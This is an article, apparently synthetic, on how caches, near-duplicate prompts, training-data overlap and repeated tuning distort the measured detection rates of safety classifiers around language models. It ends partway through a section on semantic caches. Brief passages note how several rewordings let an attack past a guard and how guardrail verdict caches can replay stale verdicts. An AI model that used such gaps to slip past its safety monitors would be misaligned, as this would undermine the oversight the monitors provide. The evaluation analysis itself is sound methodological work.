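# Repeated and fresh test prompts in evaluations of safety classifiers

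## What a detection rate measures and what it means to repeat a test prompt

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or guard model, is a model that labels a prompt or response as harmful or acceptable. Companies that run chatbots and other products on large language models put these classifiers around the main model to stop dangerous requests and answers. Developers usually report a classifier's quality as its detection rate, the share of harmful test items that it flags. People care about this rate because it suggests how the classifier will handle prompts nobody has sent yet. But evaluations involve a lot of repetition. Testing software returns saved answers, datasets hold several wordings of one request, and developers train on public collections that overlap with public test sets. Each kind of repetition changes the meaning of the detection rate in a different way.

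A guard can sit in front of the main model, behind it, or both. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the main model generates anything, so blocking a prompt also avoids running the main model. An output guard reads the answer, which is the only place some harms appear. For example, a media generator can receive a benign prompt and still make an inappropriate image (Artificial Analysis, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, produced in partnership with NVIDIA). Output guards can also work while the answer is appearing on the screen. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, built one that re-reads the answer after every sentence and halts it when the text looks harmful enough. It cut off 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, and 28.5% of benign ones.

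### From a score to a verdict

A text counts as "harmful enough" if its score passes a threshold. Most classifiers compute this score first, often as a probability between 0 and 1 that the text is harmful. If the classifier is itself a language model, the score can come from the probabilities it assigns to its next word. Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, begins its output with "safe" or "unsafe", and *TWGuard* (2026) derives its score from the probability of that first token.

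The threshold turns the score into a verdict. A prompt that scores 0.6 counts as harmful if the threshold is 0.5 and as acceptable if it is 0.7. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets the operator set the threshold anywhere between 0 and 1. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026), a small guard for Russian and English, picks whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" scores higher, which amounts to a fixed threshold of 0.5. *PGuard* (2026) has a separate threshold for each category of harm, with different ones for queries and responses, ranging from 10% to 99%.

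### Detection rate and false positive rate

Moving the threshold changes the detection rate and the false positive rate together. The detection rate, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags. The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags.

Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guards on 79,331 items. Qwen Guard had the highest detection rate of the 14. Scaled down to about a thousand items, its results look like this (rounding brings the total to 1,001):

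| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items | 460 | 88 | 548 |
| Acceptable items | 209 | 244 | 453 |

Qwen Guard flagged 460 of the 548 harmful texts, a detection rate of 84%, and 209 of the 453 acceptable texts, a false positive rate of 46%. The detection rate alone doesn't show how often a classifier flags acceptable texts, and a program that flags every text would beat Qwen Guard with a detection rate of 100%. All the acceptable texts came from one dataset, where an automated toxicity score decided which texts counted as harmful, so some of the 209 are probably borderline texts that scored just below the cutoff.

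Qwen Guard has a third label, "controversial", which Harsh and colleagues counted as harmful. When they counted it as acceptable instead, with the same model and items, the detection rate fell from 83.97% to 46.75%. The false positive rate also fell, to about 7%, calculated from their published recall and precision.

A test set with hardly any acceptable items hides this trade completely. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, tested a Polish classifier on a set in which 505 of 520 items are requests about crime. Thresholds fitted to that set gave strong scores and, on a different set that did contain safe text, flagged every safe item. After the team refitted the thresholds on more balanced data, the same model flagged 5.5% of safe text, and its score on the crime-heavy set dropped from 0.700 to 0.496. (The score is macro F1, which combines detection with the share of flags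 that are right and averages over categories.)

Researchers therefore commonly fix the false positive rate first and then measure how many harmful items the classifier still catches. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) reports on a classifier that writes out its reasoning before each verdict. At its default threshold, it caught 76.9% of harmful items with a false positive rate of 15.3%, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught 13.8%. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares a small classifier with a reasoning guard that had nearly the same overall F1. At a 1% false positive rate, the small classifier caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

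When attacks are rare, a defence that wrongly interrupts only 1% of benign interactions can still make more mistaken interventions than correct ones. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of 100,000 interactions, of which 1,000 are attacks. If the defence stops 90% of the attacks, it makes 900 correct interventions and 990 mistaken ones.

Both rates also depend on which items the tester picked. In *COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026), a model without special training flagged 85 of 238 legitimate questions about law and compliance, many of which contained alarming keywords. Ordinary traffic would presumably have produced fewer false alarms. A detection rate likewise describes one classifier at one threshold on one collection of harmful items, and how well it predicts detection of new prompts depends on how well that collection represents them.

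### Four meanings of "repeated"

Repetition can distort the estimated detection rate and its error bar, the range that shows how far the rate might move if the tester drew a different sample. It can also weaken the claim that the result carries over to new prompts. A test can have a rate that is too high, an error bar that is too narrow, or both.

The examples use a harmless prompt, "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" A classifier should let it through, so it tests the false positive rate rather than the detection rate, but everything below applies to harmful prompts in the same way.

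**A cache can return earlier verdicts.** A tester sends the knife question ten times to see whether the classifier's verdict changes. The testing software has a response cache, a store of earlier outputs, so it runs the classifier once and returns nine copies. The ten identical verdicts therefore don't measure consistency, and any error bar computed from them is too narrow. If the developer has since installed a new version, the estimate is wrong because the cached verdicts came from the old one. Deployed guardrails can also have a verdict cache, which returns an earlier label without running the classifier. A response cache saves money without harming the estimate if the classifier is unchanged and always gives the same output for the same input.

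**The same item counts several times.** The test set contains both the knife question and "What's the best way to put an edge on a chef's knife?" These are near-duplicates, meaning they make essentially the same request in different words. A group of near-duplicates that test one harmful request is an intent cluster. If a classifier catches eight of ten distinct harmful requests, its detection rate is 80%. If the tester adds nine rewordings of a request it catches, and it catches those too, the rate rises to 17 out of 19, or 89%. Adding nine rewordings of a request it misses could lower the rate to 8 out of 19, or 42%. If the tester instead includes every item ten times, the rate stays at 80% and only the error bar is wrong, because it is calculated from an apparent sample of 100.

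Oblakov and colleagues have an English and a Russian test for prompt injection, text that tries to override a system's instructions. Both are translations of the same 4,417 items, and the team says they are not independent benchmarks. Their test of disguised requests applies eight disguises, such as swapped characters or the wrong keyboard layout. It has 2,756 harmful rows, almost exactly eight times the 345 harmful examples in the undisguised synthetic subset, so the number of distinct harmful requests is probably in the hundreds. The disguised copies are still useful for finding out whether a disguise defeats the classifier.

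A test item is contaminated if it was also in the training data. Suppose the training data included the knife question with the label "acceptable". A correct verdict on the test may then reflect a general ability to recognise harmless questions or a learned link between this one sentence and its label, and the test result doesn't show which. Contamination usually undermines the claim that the measured rate carries over to new prompts, because the rate is too high. Adding more contaminated items makes the problem worse, because the error bar narrows around an estimate that is still too high.

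Test sets can overlap heavily with training data. Oblakov and colleagues report a detection rate of 0.999 on their Russian injection test, but at least 27.1% of that test overlaps the training data. Górski and colleagues found 899 of the 900 items of one public benchmark in their own training pool and dropped the benchmark from their evaluation. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a model whose training data included three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.27% on them, compared with 42.47% for a model trained on clean data. The benchmarks tested reasoning, so the size of the gap may not transfer to safety classifiers.

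**Someone has seen the prompt before.** Developers notice that their classifier blocks the knife question, raise the threshold until it passes, and then report results on the same test set. Or an operator sees the question in last month's logs and adds it to a list of approved questions. In both cases, the system does well on this question, even though it was never in the training data, for reasons that may not help with the next one. The test result therefore tends to overestimate how well the system will do on new prompts.

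Górski and colleagues disclose that they chose their best model on the same benchmark they used to compare it with a rival, and that they tuned their own thresholds but left the rival's at the default. In that comparison, their model led by 0.699 to 0.619 in macro F1. When both systems were tuned on the same data, the rival led by 0.782 to 0.712. The uncertainty was wide enough that neither lead is secure.

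### When repetition leaves the rate alone or lowers it

Repetition can also lower the detection rate, as when the test includes the nine rewordings of a missed request or the cache is full of misses from an older, weaker version of the classifier. A mislabeled training example can teach the classifier the wrong verdict for the matching test prompt.

Known overlap also doesn't reliably indicate how much a score has gained. At least 21.3% of one set of English prompts overlapped the training data of HiveTraceGuard-Pro, yet most of the other guards in its 15-model comparison scored higher on that set. *StepGuard* (2026) tested the effect by retraining its guard for the individual steps of AI agents without examples whose tools closely resembled the benchmark's, and found no systematic drop. For a general language model, *IronLLM* (2026) reports differences of at most 2.5 points on most benchmarks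 after cleaning, with a few scores rising slightly. These results depend on the overlap that the developers found, but they are a reason to measure the effect of contamination rather than assume it.

### A fresh computation and a fresh item

Cache-busting is any step that forces a new computation in place of a stored result. The tester might switch the cache off or add a nonce, a unique, meaningless value that keeps the request from matching any stored entry. Of the items listed above, this addresses only stored answers. If the knife question was in the training data, a nonce makes the software run the classifier again, but the classifier has already learned the question's label, so the test still measures memory. Ten copies of the question with different nonces still test only one request. A nonce also doesn't change a threshold that the developers adjusted to let the question through.

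Rerunning a classifier on the same prompt also tends to give the same verdict. In Na's work on text guards, a reasoning guard generated its reasoning several times for each input, and the majority verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs. In the study of streamed answers, repeated runs changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Those guards have some randomness, but a classifier that reads the text once and samples nothing should give the same verdict every time, apart from small numerical differences. Rerunning the knife question can therefore show how consistent the classifier is on that question, but it provides very little evidence about how the classifier handles questions about lawnmowers.

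That requires a fresh item, one that neither the classifier nor its developers have met and that is not a near-duplicate of one they have. Near-duplicates are the hard part to rule out. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that deleting exact copies from the training data does not end contamination, since paraphrases, discussions and synthetic examples can carry the same information. Translations can carry it too, and Oblakov and colleagues searched for overlap only within each language. They caution that the low overlap they measured for their English injection test does not establish that the test is independent of the training data. Freshness matters in practice, as guard models did markedly worse on newly written prompts in at least one comparison, *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025).

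A test set also stops being fresh once developers use its results to make decisions about the classifier. Three of the four internal test sets behind HiveTraceGuard-Pro influenced decisions during development. The team held back the fourth, which has 156 requests and 156 responses, and queried it once, after the model was final. Results from such a small set have a wide error bar, but its items did not influence the model. If the developers study the misses and change the classifier, they will need another fresh set.

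## What statistics says about repeated test items

School algebra is usually enough to calculate how much repeating test items shifts a detection rate or narrows its error bar. Repeated tuning against one test set is the exception and needs a more elaborate theory.

### Unequal counting

Suppose a test set covers C harmful requests. The first appears in m₁ wordings, of which the classifier catches a share p₁, the next in m₂ wordings with a share p₂, and so on. Counting every item once gives each request a weight equal to its number of wordings:

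rate per item = (m₁p₁ + m₂p₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Averaging within each intent cluster before averaging across clusters gives every request the same weight:

rate per intent = (p₁ + p₂ + …) / C

A test set might cover 100 requests. Twenty are easy and have ten wordings each, and the classifier catches 95% of those 200 items. The other 80 are hard and have one wording each, and the classifier catches half of them. In total, it catches 190 + 40 = 230 of the 280 items, or 82.1%. If each request counts equally, the rate is (20 × 95% + 80 × 50%) / 100 = 59%.

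The gap between the two rates equals the covariance of m and p divided by the average number of wordings, here 0.648 / 2.8, or 23.1 points. Copying therefore inflates the rate only if the classifier does better on the requests with many wordings. That is plausible for safety data, since famous attack prompts are probably copied often and also get a lot of attention from developers.

Medical statisticians have the same problem in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. If outcomes differ between large and small hospitals, the average over patients differs from the average over hospitals. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* calls this "informative cluster size". The *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus guideline for such trials, treats the weighting as part of the question the trial is meant to answer. The same applies to tests of a safety classifier.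 If the test set is a random sample of real traffic, popular requests appear often because users send them often, and the rate per item correctly estimates the share of harmful traffic that the classifier stops. If a script produced ten rewordings of some requests and none of others, the weights reflect how the script worked rather than how often users send each request.

Comparisons between classifiers depend less on the choice of average than the rates themselves do. According to *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials*, the two averages of a difference between proportions disagree only if the difference varies with cluster size. Suppose a second classifier catches 85% of the easy items above and 40% of the hard ones. It scores 72.1% per item and 49% per intent, ten points below the first classifier on both averages. But a classifier that is better on hard requests and worse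 on easy ones could score lower than the first per item and higher per intent.

### Overlap with the training data

Let f be the share of harmful test items that were also in the training data, a the classifier's detection rate on those items, and b its rate on the new ones. Then

measured rate = f × a + (1 − f) × b

If 40% of the items overlap and the classifier catches 98% of them, but only 60% of the new ones, the measured rate is 39.2 + 36.0 = 75.2%. Solving for b recovers the rate on new items:

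b = (measured rate − f × a) / (1 − f) = (75.2 − 39.2) / 0.6 = 60%

A developer who has the list of overlapping items can measure b directly by scoring the new items separately. An outsider who knows only f and the measured rate can still calculate a minimum for b, because a cannot exceed 100%. Here b is at least (75.2 − 40) / 0.6 = 58.7%.

That floor is useful for the Russian injection test of Oblakov and colleagues, where the detection rate was 0.999 and at least 27.1% of the test overlapped the training data. If the overlap is spread evenly over the harmful items, the classifier must have caught at least about 99.8% of the remaining ones, even if it caught every overlapping item. So the overlap the team found cannot explain the high score, though overlap they did not find might.

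If a search for overlap misses some repeated items, the score remains partly inflated. Suppose the search in the 40% example finds only half of the overlapping items. The set treated as clean then contains 20 memorised items for every 60 new ones. The classifier catches 69.5% of this set, which is 9.5 percentage points more than it catches of new items alone.

Memory may not explain the whole difference between 98% and 60%, though, because the overlapping items could be easier. If the classifier would have caught 70% of them without training on them, it would have scored 64% on the whole test, so training on them added 11.2 points. Retraining the classifier without those items, much as StepGuard's developers did, would test this directly. Scores from other classifiers that never trained on the items give a rougher indication of how hard they are.

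### Error bars for near-duplicates

The usual error bar for a detection rate p on n independent items is

95% margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 520 independent items and a rate of 90%, the margin of error is 2.6 points. If the 520 items are instead 104 requests in five wordings each, a classifier that catches one wording of a request will usually catch the other four, so the later wordings add less information than the first.

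To see how much less, take a cluster of m items whose verdicts each have variance v, with a correlation r between any two of them. The variance of their sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances of size rv. Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

(mv + m(m − 1)rv) / m² = (v / m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

For independent items, the result would be v / m. The extra factor, 1 + (m − 1)r, is called the design effect in survey research. With m = 5 and r = 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, so the 520 items carry as much information as 520 / 4.2 ≈ 124 independent ones. The 95% margin of error grows from 2.6 to 5.3 points. The effective sample would be 520 at r = 0 and 104, the number of requests, at r = 1.

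Real clusters differ in size, and nobody knows r in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences that estimates the correlation from the results themselves:

(clustered SE)² = (ordinary SE)² + (1 / n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s is 1 for a caught item and 0 for a missed one, s̄ is the overall catch rate, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same cluster. At a catch rate of 90%, a pair of misses adds 0.81 to the sum, a pair of catches adds 0.01, and a pair with one of each subtracts 0.09. The error bar therefore widens most when the classifier misses every item in a cluster.

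Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three general benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What forms a cluster | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about one passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | Questions about one passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | One question in many languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

MGSM is the closest to a safety test with translated prompts. It has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten versions. The ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions, so the 2,500 items give about as much information as 700 independent ones. Correlations between rewordings of a harmful request could be higher or lower, and RACE-H shows that correlations between related items can be small enough to ignore. *evalci* (2026), a Python library that computes clustered intervals, attributes the threefold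 ratio to repeated sampling of one item, but that ratio comes from different questions about the same passage.

Clustering corrects only the error bar. In the earlier example with 280 items, it would widen the margin around 82.1% without changing the estimate. It also depends on the tester recognising the near-duplicates, because two wordings of the same item placed in separate clusters are still treated as independent.

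The formula with 1.96 is also less reliable when the effective sample is small, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many independent observations. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using the formula with fewer than a few hundred data points. They also found that bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed results, perform poorly on small tests, and they recommend Bayesian intervals or frequentist methods better suited to small samples. For 124 effective items and an observed rate of 90%, the standard formula gives 84.7% to 95.3%, while the Wilson interval, a common alternative for proportions, gives 83.5% to 94.1%.

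### Why more calls cannot replace more items

Some classifiers give different verdicts on the same item from one call to the next. Let pᵢ be the chance that the classifier flags item i on a single call. If a tester sends N independent items K times each,

variance of the rate = (1 / N) × (between-item variance + within-item variance / K)

The between-item variance measures how much pᵢ differs from item to item. The within-item variance is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is zero for an item that the classifier always or never flags. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the name "data variance" for the first and "prediction variance" for the second. More calls per item reduce only the noise from prediction variance, while more items reduce the noise from both.

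Suppose a classifier always catches 85% of harmful items, never catches 10%, and catches the remaining 5% half the time. Its detection rate is 87.5%, its between-item variance is 0.0969, and its within-item variance is 0.0125. A tester who sends 100 items once each gets a 95% margin of error of 6.5 percentage points. Sending each item ten times takes 1,000 calls and reduces the margin to 6.1 points. Using the 1,000 calls on 1,000 different items would reduce it to 2.0 points.

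Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the two parts for 16 language models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem for each of two prompts. The correlation between runs on the same problem ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the error bar by 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model passed or failed all five runs on about 80% of the problems, so there was little variation between runs to average out. These results cover only coding at one randomness setting, and a classifier would have its own split. In this study, two or three runs per problem were enough to estimate the split.

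Zhou and colleagues also calculated that pooling all the runs as if they were independent gives an interval about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about the same 99 problems, the interval is about twice as wide as it should be, because pooling counts differences in difficulty between problems as random noise. With the correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

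If a classifier always returns the same verdict for the same input, the within-item variance is zero and repeating an item adds no information. Turning down a model's randomness to reach that state is a poor way to gain precision, because it can change the average score. In a hypothetical example from Miller, the average rises from 67% to 75% because the model is now always right on questions it used to get right more often than not. The new score describes the model at the new setting, which may not be the setting in use.

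Replayed answers add no information. If a response cache returns the first verdict on each of the 100 items nine more times, the margin of error stays at 6.5 points, but a tester who treats the 1,000 logged verdicts as independent would report 2.0 points. The replays also reduce the estimated within-item variance to zero. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that caching by the model provider would break their assumption of independent runs, and they did not monitor for it.

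Rewordings fall between new items and repeated calls. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how sensitive models are to changes in the prompt, treats variants as nested within items. For C requests with m wordings each and K calls per wording, the same reasoning gives

variance of the rate = (between requests) / C + (between wordings) / (C × m) + (between calls) / (C × m × K)

Extra wordings reduce the second and third terms, but only extra requests reduce the first. *Brittlebench* used one call per wording, so it could not separate the last two terms. A safety test with one call per wording likewise cannot show whether the classifier missed a rewording because of the wording or by chance.

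### One-way memory

Suppose a tester sends each harmful item k times and counts it as detected if the classifier flags it at least once. If each call has an independent chance p of a flag, the classifier misses the item only by missing it k times in a row:

reported rate = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a classifier flags an item with probability p = 0.6 on each independent run, and the item counts as flagged when any of k = 5 runs flags it, the reported rate is 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%. A verdict cache that stores only flags also raises the reported rate over time, because the classifier retests passed items at each visit while flagged items stay flagged.

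The false positive rate rises by the same formula. A classifier that flags 5% of acceptable items on one call will flag 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6% of them at least once in five calls. Reporting the 99% alongside the 5% would combine the detection rate for five calls with the false positive rate for one.

The 99% is a worst case, since it assumes that the classifier has the same 60% chance on every item. If the classifier always catches 50% of the items, never catches 30%, and catches the remaining 20% half the time, one call still detects 60% of the items, but five calls detect only 69.4%. Repeated calls can add detections or false positives only on items that the classifier sometimes flags.

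Counting any flag as a success can also give a high score to a classifier that is easy to get past. An attacker who tries five wordings needs only one to pass. If the classifier catches each wording with an independent chance of 60%, it stops all five only 0.6⁵ = 7.8% of the time, but the any-flag rule would score it at 99%.

### Tuning repeatedly against one test set

Developers can inflate a detection rate by choosing the version that scores best on the test, even if no items are copied or memorised. Suppose a team tries 20 versions that all have a true detection rate of 90%, on 520 independent items. Each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, and the highest of 20 independent scores is on average almost 1.9 standard errors above the true rate, so the best-scoring version will score a little over 92% on average. If near-duplicates cut the effective sample size to 124, it will score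 nearly 95%. Versions of one classifier tend to make the same mistakes, so the actual inflation is smaller.

A standard correction for multiple comparisons can handle this if the team fixes the 20 versions in advance. It fails when each score influences the design of the next version. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this failure on random data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a coin flip as the label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set and about 50% on fresh data.

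**The reusable holdout.** Dwork and colleagues proposed putting a program called Thresholdout between the developer and the holdout set. It would work as follows for a detection rate.

1. The evaluator sets a tolerance, such as 4 points, and a budget B for the number of corrections the program may give.
2. The developer submits a classifier, and the program computes its detection rate on the training set and on the holdout set.
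3. If the two rates differ by less than the tolerance, to which the program adds some random noise, it returns the training rate. The developer learns only that the rates roughly agree.
4. If they differ by more, the program returns the holdout rate plus noise and reduces the budget by one.
5. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

The noise and the limited answers keep the developer from learning much about any single holdout item. Dwork and colleagues make this precise with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a program's output hardly changes when one record in its data changes. A classifier designed using such outputs therefore can't depend much on any one item's peculiarities.

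Dwork and colleagues prove that, with a large enough holdout set, every answer is close to the true rate with high probability, as long as the number of submissions that overfit the training set stays below the budget. The required size grows only with the logarithm of the total number of submissions, but the theorem's constants are large. For 100 submissions, a budget of 10, an error of at most 5 points and 95% confidence, it requires about 55 million holdout items. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and in their experiment the program prevented the overfitting with 10,000 holdout items.

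*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) addresses machine learning competitions in which teams submit repeatedly to a public ranking. Its method needs no training rate and adds no noise.

1. The organiser sets a step size, such as 2 points.
2. For each submission, the program computes the score on the hidden test set.
3. If the score beats the previous best by more than the step, the program publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
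4. Otherwise, it publishes the previous best again.

If the best published detection rate is 80%, a new version that catches 80.8% receives a reported score of 80%. A version that catches 82.4% receives 82%, and so does a later one that catches 81.5%. Developers therefore can't learn from small random differences between versions.

The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the quality of each submission. For k submissions and n test items, the published best is, with high probability, within order (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) of the true best, however the developer chooses the submissions. An ordinary leaderboard can have an error of order √(k / n). To show this, Blum and Hardt submitted random guesses, kept those that scored above 50%, and combined them by majority vote. With 4,000 test labels, the combined guess's score was strongly inflated on the ordinary leaderboard but only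 slightly biased on the Ladder.

This guarantee is also too weak to certify a result on a small safety test. With 520 independent items and 100 submissions, the error bound is at least about 41 points, whatever the step size. The bound protects against the worst possible developer, and Blum and Hardt found that this much protection was unnecessary in an ordinary competition. When they reran 1,785 real submissions through a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, the ranking barely changed, because little overfitting had occurred.

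Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run, they tried 30 settings and compared the one that scored best on the test set with the one that scored best on separate validation data. On the two image tasks, test-set tuning gained nothing in 41% and 48% of runs, nearly always because both methods picked the same setting. Across the two image tasks and a paraphrase task, the average gain was smaller than the normal variation between runs for 20 of 24 model-task combinations. Rankings hardly changed when all models were tuned the same way, but a model tuned on the test set had an advantage over one tuned on validation data. Górski and colleagues disclosed a similarly uneven comparison.

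*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one explanation for such mild results: similar models make similar errors, which gives developers fewer chances to exploit noise. Blum and Hardt offer another explanation, that developers who react only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder.

Safety classifiers may have less protection. They usually choose between two labels, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that having more classes helps limit overfitting. Safety benchmarks also often report a separate score for each category of harm. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the Ladder's advantage can disappear when a benchmark reports many criteria, because a submission can then be the new best in many ways. They attacked four language-model benchmarks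 with thousands of submissions. When the leaderboard revealed scores for individual tasks, even under restrictions, the gap between the reused test and held-out data reached an average of 8.4 points at the 90th percentile of trials. When it revealed only new overall records, the gap was 4.1 points. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development.

A team with several accounts can weaken the Ladder too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

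### Conditions for harmless repetition

The same formulas give the conditions under which repetition leaves the detection rate unchanged or lowers it.

| Form of repetition | Leaves the rate unchanged if | Lowers the rate if |
|---|---|---|
| Several wordings per request | The number of wordings is unrelated to difficulty | Hard requests have the most wordings |
| Overlap with training data | Training on the items did not change their verdicts | Wrong training labels taught the classifier to pass them |
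| Replayed verdicts | The classifier has not changed since the cache stored them | They come from a weaker version |
| One-way memory | The classifier never changes its verdict on an item | The store keeps only passes |
| Tuning on the test set | The chosen version would also have won on separate data | Only by chance, if the test items are unusually hard |

If the numbers in the counting example are reversed, so that 80 easy requests have one wording each and 20 hard ones have ten, the same classifier scores 62.9% per item and 86% per intent. A store that keeps only passes would lower the rate even more, because an item stays flagged only if the classifier flags it on every visit. If the classifier flags each item with 60% probability per call and its verdicts are independent, 7.8% of items would still be flagged after five visits. A false positive rate of 5% would fall almost to zero.

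## How caches in test software and guardrails replay old verdicts

A cache matches a new request to a stored verdict using a key, which is a label built from selected details of the request. If the key leaves out a detail that affects the verdict, the cache can return a verdict that the current classifier would not give.

### How a lookup works

A cached call to a classifier usually goes like this.

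1. The software builds a key from parts of the request, such as the model's name, the text and the settings. It often runs them through a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short code.
2. It searches its store for an entry with that key.
3. If it finds one (a hit), it returns the stored verdict without running the classifier.
4. If it finds none (a miss), it runs the classifier, returns the verdict and stores a copy under the key.
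5. It deletes the entry after a set time, or when the store runs out of room.

Suppose a tester sends the question "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" to a classifier named "guard-latest" on Monday, and on Tuesday the developer puts a new model behind that name. If the tester then sends the same question again, the cache key still matches and the software returns Monday's verdict. Changing one letter of the question would change the key, so the software would run the new model.

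### Keys and defaults in testing tools

Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), stores model outputs only if the tester turns on caching. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, the key for each stored output contains the model's name and web address, the full message history, the generation settings, the available tools and the epoch number. An epoch is one pass through the test set, so five epochs produce five separate answers per item. Entries last a week unless the tester chooses another period. UK AISI warns that many model names are aliases, which can point to different versions over time, and recommends an explicit version name.

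Safety classifiers have aliases too. *Moderation*, OpenAI's guide to its harmful-content classifier, uses the alias "omni-moderation-latest" in its examples. The sample response contains the same alias, so a log of such responses would not show which version gave each verdict. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the alias and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibration. It also offers a dated snapshot, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", which stays fixed.

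Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, caches answers by default. According to Promptfoo's *Caching*, they are kept for 14 days unless the tester changes the setting, under a key made from the provider, its configuration, the prompt and, where they apply, the test's variables. If the tester asks for several repeats, each repeat is cached separately, so three repeats of an item produce three answers. Running the whole test again can return the same three answers from the cache.

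Promptfoo used to switch its cache off whenever a tester asked for more than one repeat. *fix(cache): cache repeated evals by repeat index* (mldangelo-oai, 2026) changed this by caching each repeat separately. In the developer's own check, a first run with two repeats gave distinct fresh answers, and a rerun returned the same answers marked as cached. Someone who runs the same consistency test on two days could therefore find perfect agreement between the days, even if the classifier often changes its verdict.

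lmms-eval, a framework for testing models that handle images as well as text, avoids part of this problem. According to lmms-eval's *Response Cache*, its main cache stores only deterministic requests. If the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is above zero, or if the request asks for several answers, the software always calls the model.

A separate lmms-eval cache has a folder for each model and identifies each item there only by its task name and document number. If a tester corrects the wording of item 17 but keeps its number, this cache can return the verdict on the old wording.

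AI GO!, an evaluation product from LatticeFlow AI, can reuse the results of a whole task. LatticeFlow AI's *Caching* describes reuse as the default, but only if the dataset version, model versions and scoring setup all match. If only the scoring setup has changed, the software keeps the model's answers and scores them again. This suits tests in which a safety classifier judges a chat model's answers, because a new classifier gets the same texts as the old one and judges them all afresh. UK AISI also recommends caching when a developer keeps adjusting the scorer.

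### Verdict caches inside a guardrail

Switching off the testing tool's cache does not affect caches inside the system it tests. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a library that runs guard models around a chat model, has a verdict cache that the operator can enable separately for each content-safety, topic-control and jailbreak-detection model. In the examples in NVIDIA's *Memory Model Cache*, caching is off when the configuration omits the cache lines.

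The library collapses runs of whitespace in the prompt, hashes the result with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and looks for an exact match. A reworded prompt therefore reaches the guard, but a repeated prompt with an extra space between words gets the stored verdict. When the cache is full, the library removes the least frequently used entry. NVIDIA mentions no time limit, though the entries disappear when the library restarts. An attack prompt that testers send every day could keep its stored verdict for as long as the server runs.

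Restarting the library with every new guard model also protects against old verdicts. In NVIDIA's examples, however, the guards run as separate services, so an operator could presumably replace a guard at the same address without restarting the library. NVIDIA describes no step that would then clear the old verdicts.

If the operator turns on statistics, the library logs the number of hits and misses at regular intervals. NVIDIA's sample log has 20 hits and 3 misses, a hit rate of 87%. A tester with access to these logs can compare the counts before and after a test, as long as nobody else is using the system. A tester can also identify hits in traces of individual requests, because hits take far less time and involve no call to a model.

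When a service runs on several servers, each server normally keeps its own cache, so a test can return a mixture of stored and fresh verdicts. With four servers and random routing, a prompt sent a second time has a one in four chance of reaching the server that stored its verdict. If the classifier was replaced after the first test, the stored verdicts come from the old classifier and the fresh ones from the new, and the tester might mistake the differences for randomness in a single classifier.

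### Semantic caches

A semantic cache looks for a similar request instead of an identical one. The software company WSO2 offers one in its gateway, a program that sits between applications and language models. WSO2's *Semantic Cache* describes how an embedding model turns each request into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The gateway then compares the vector with those of earlier requests by cosine similarity:

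similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

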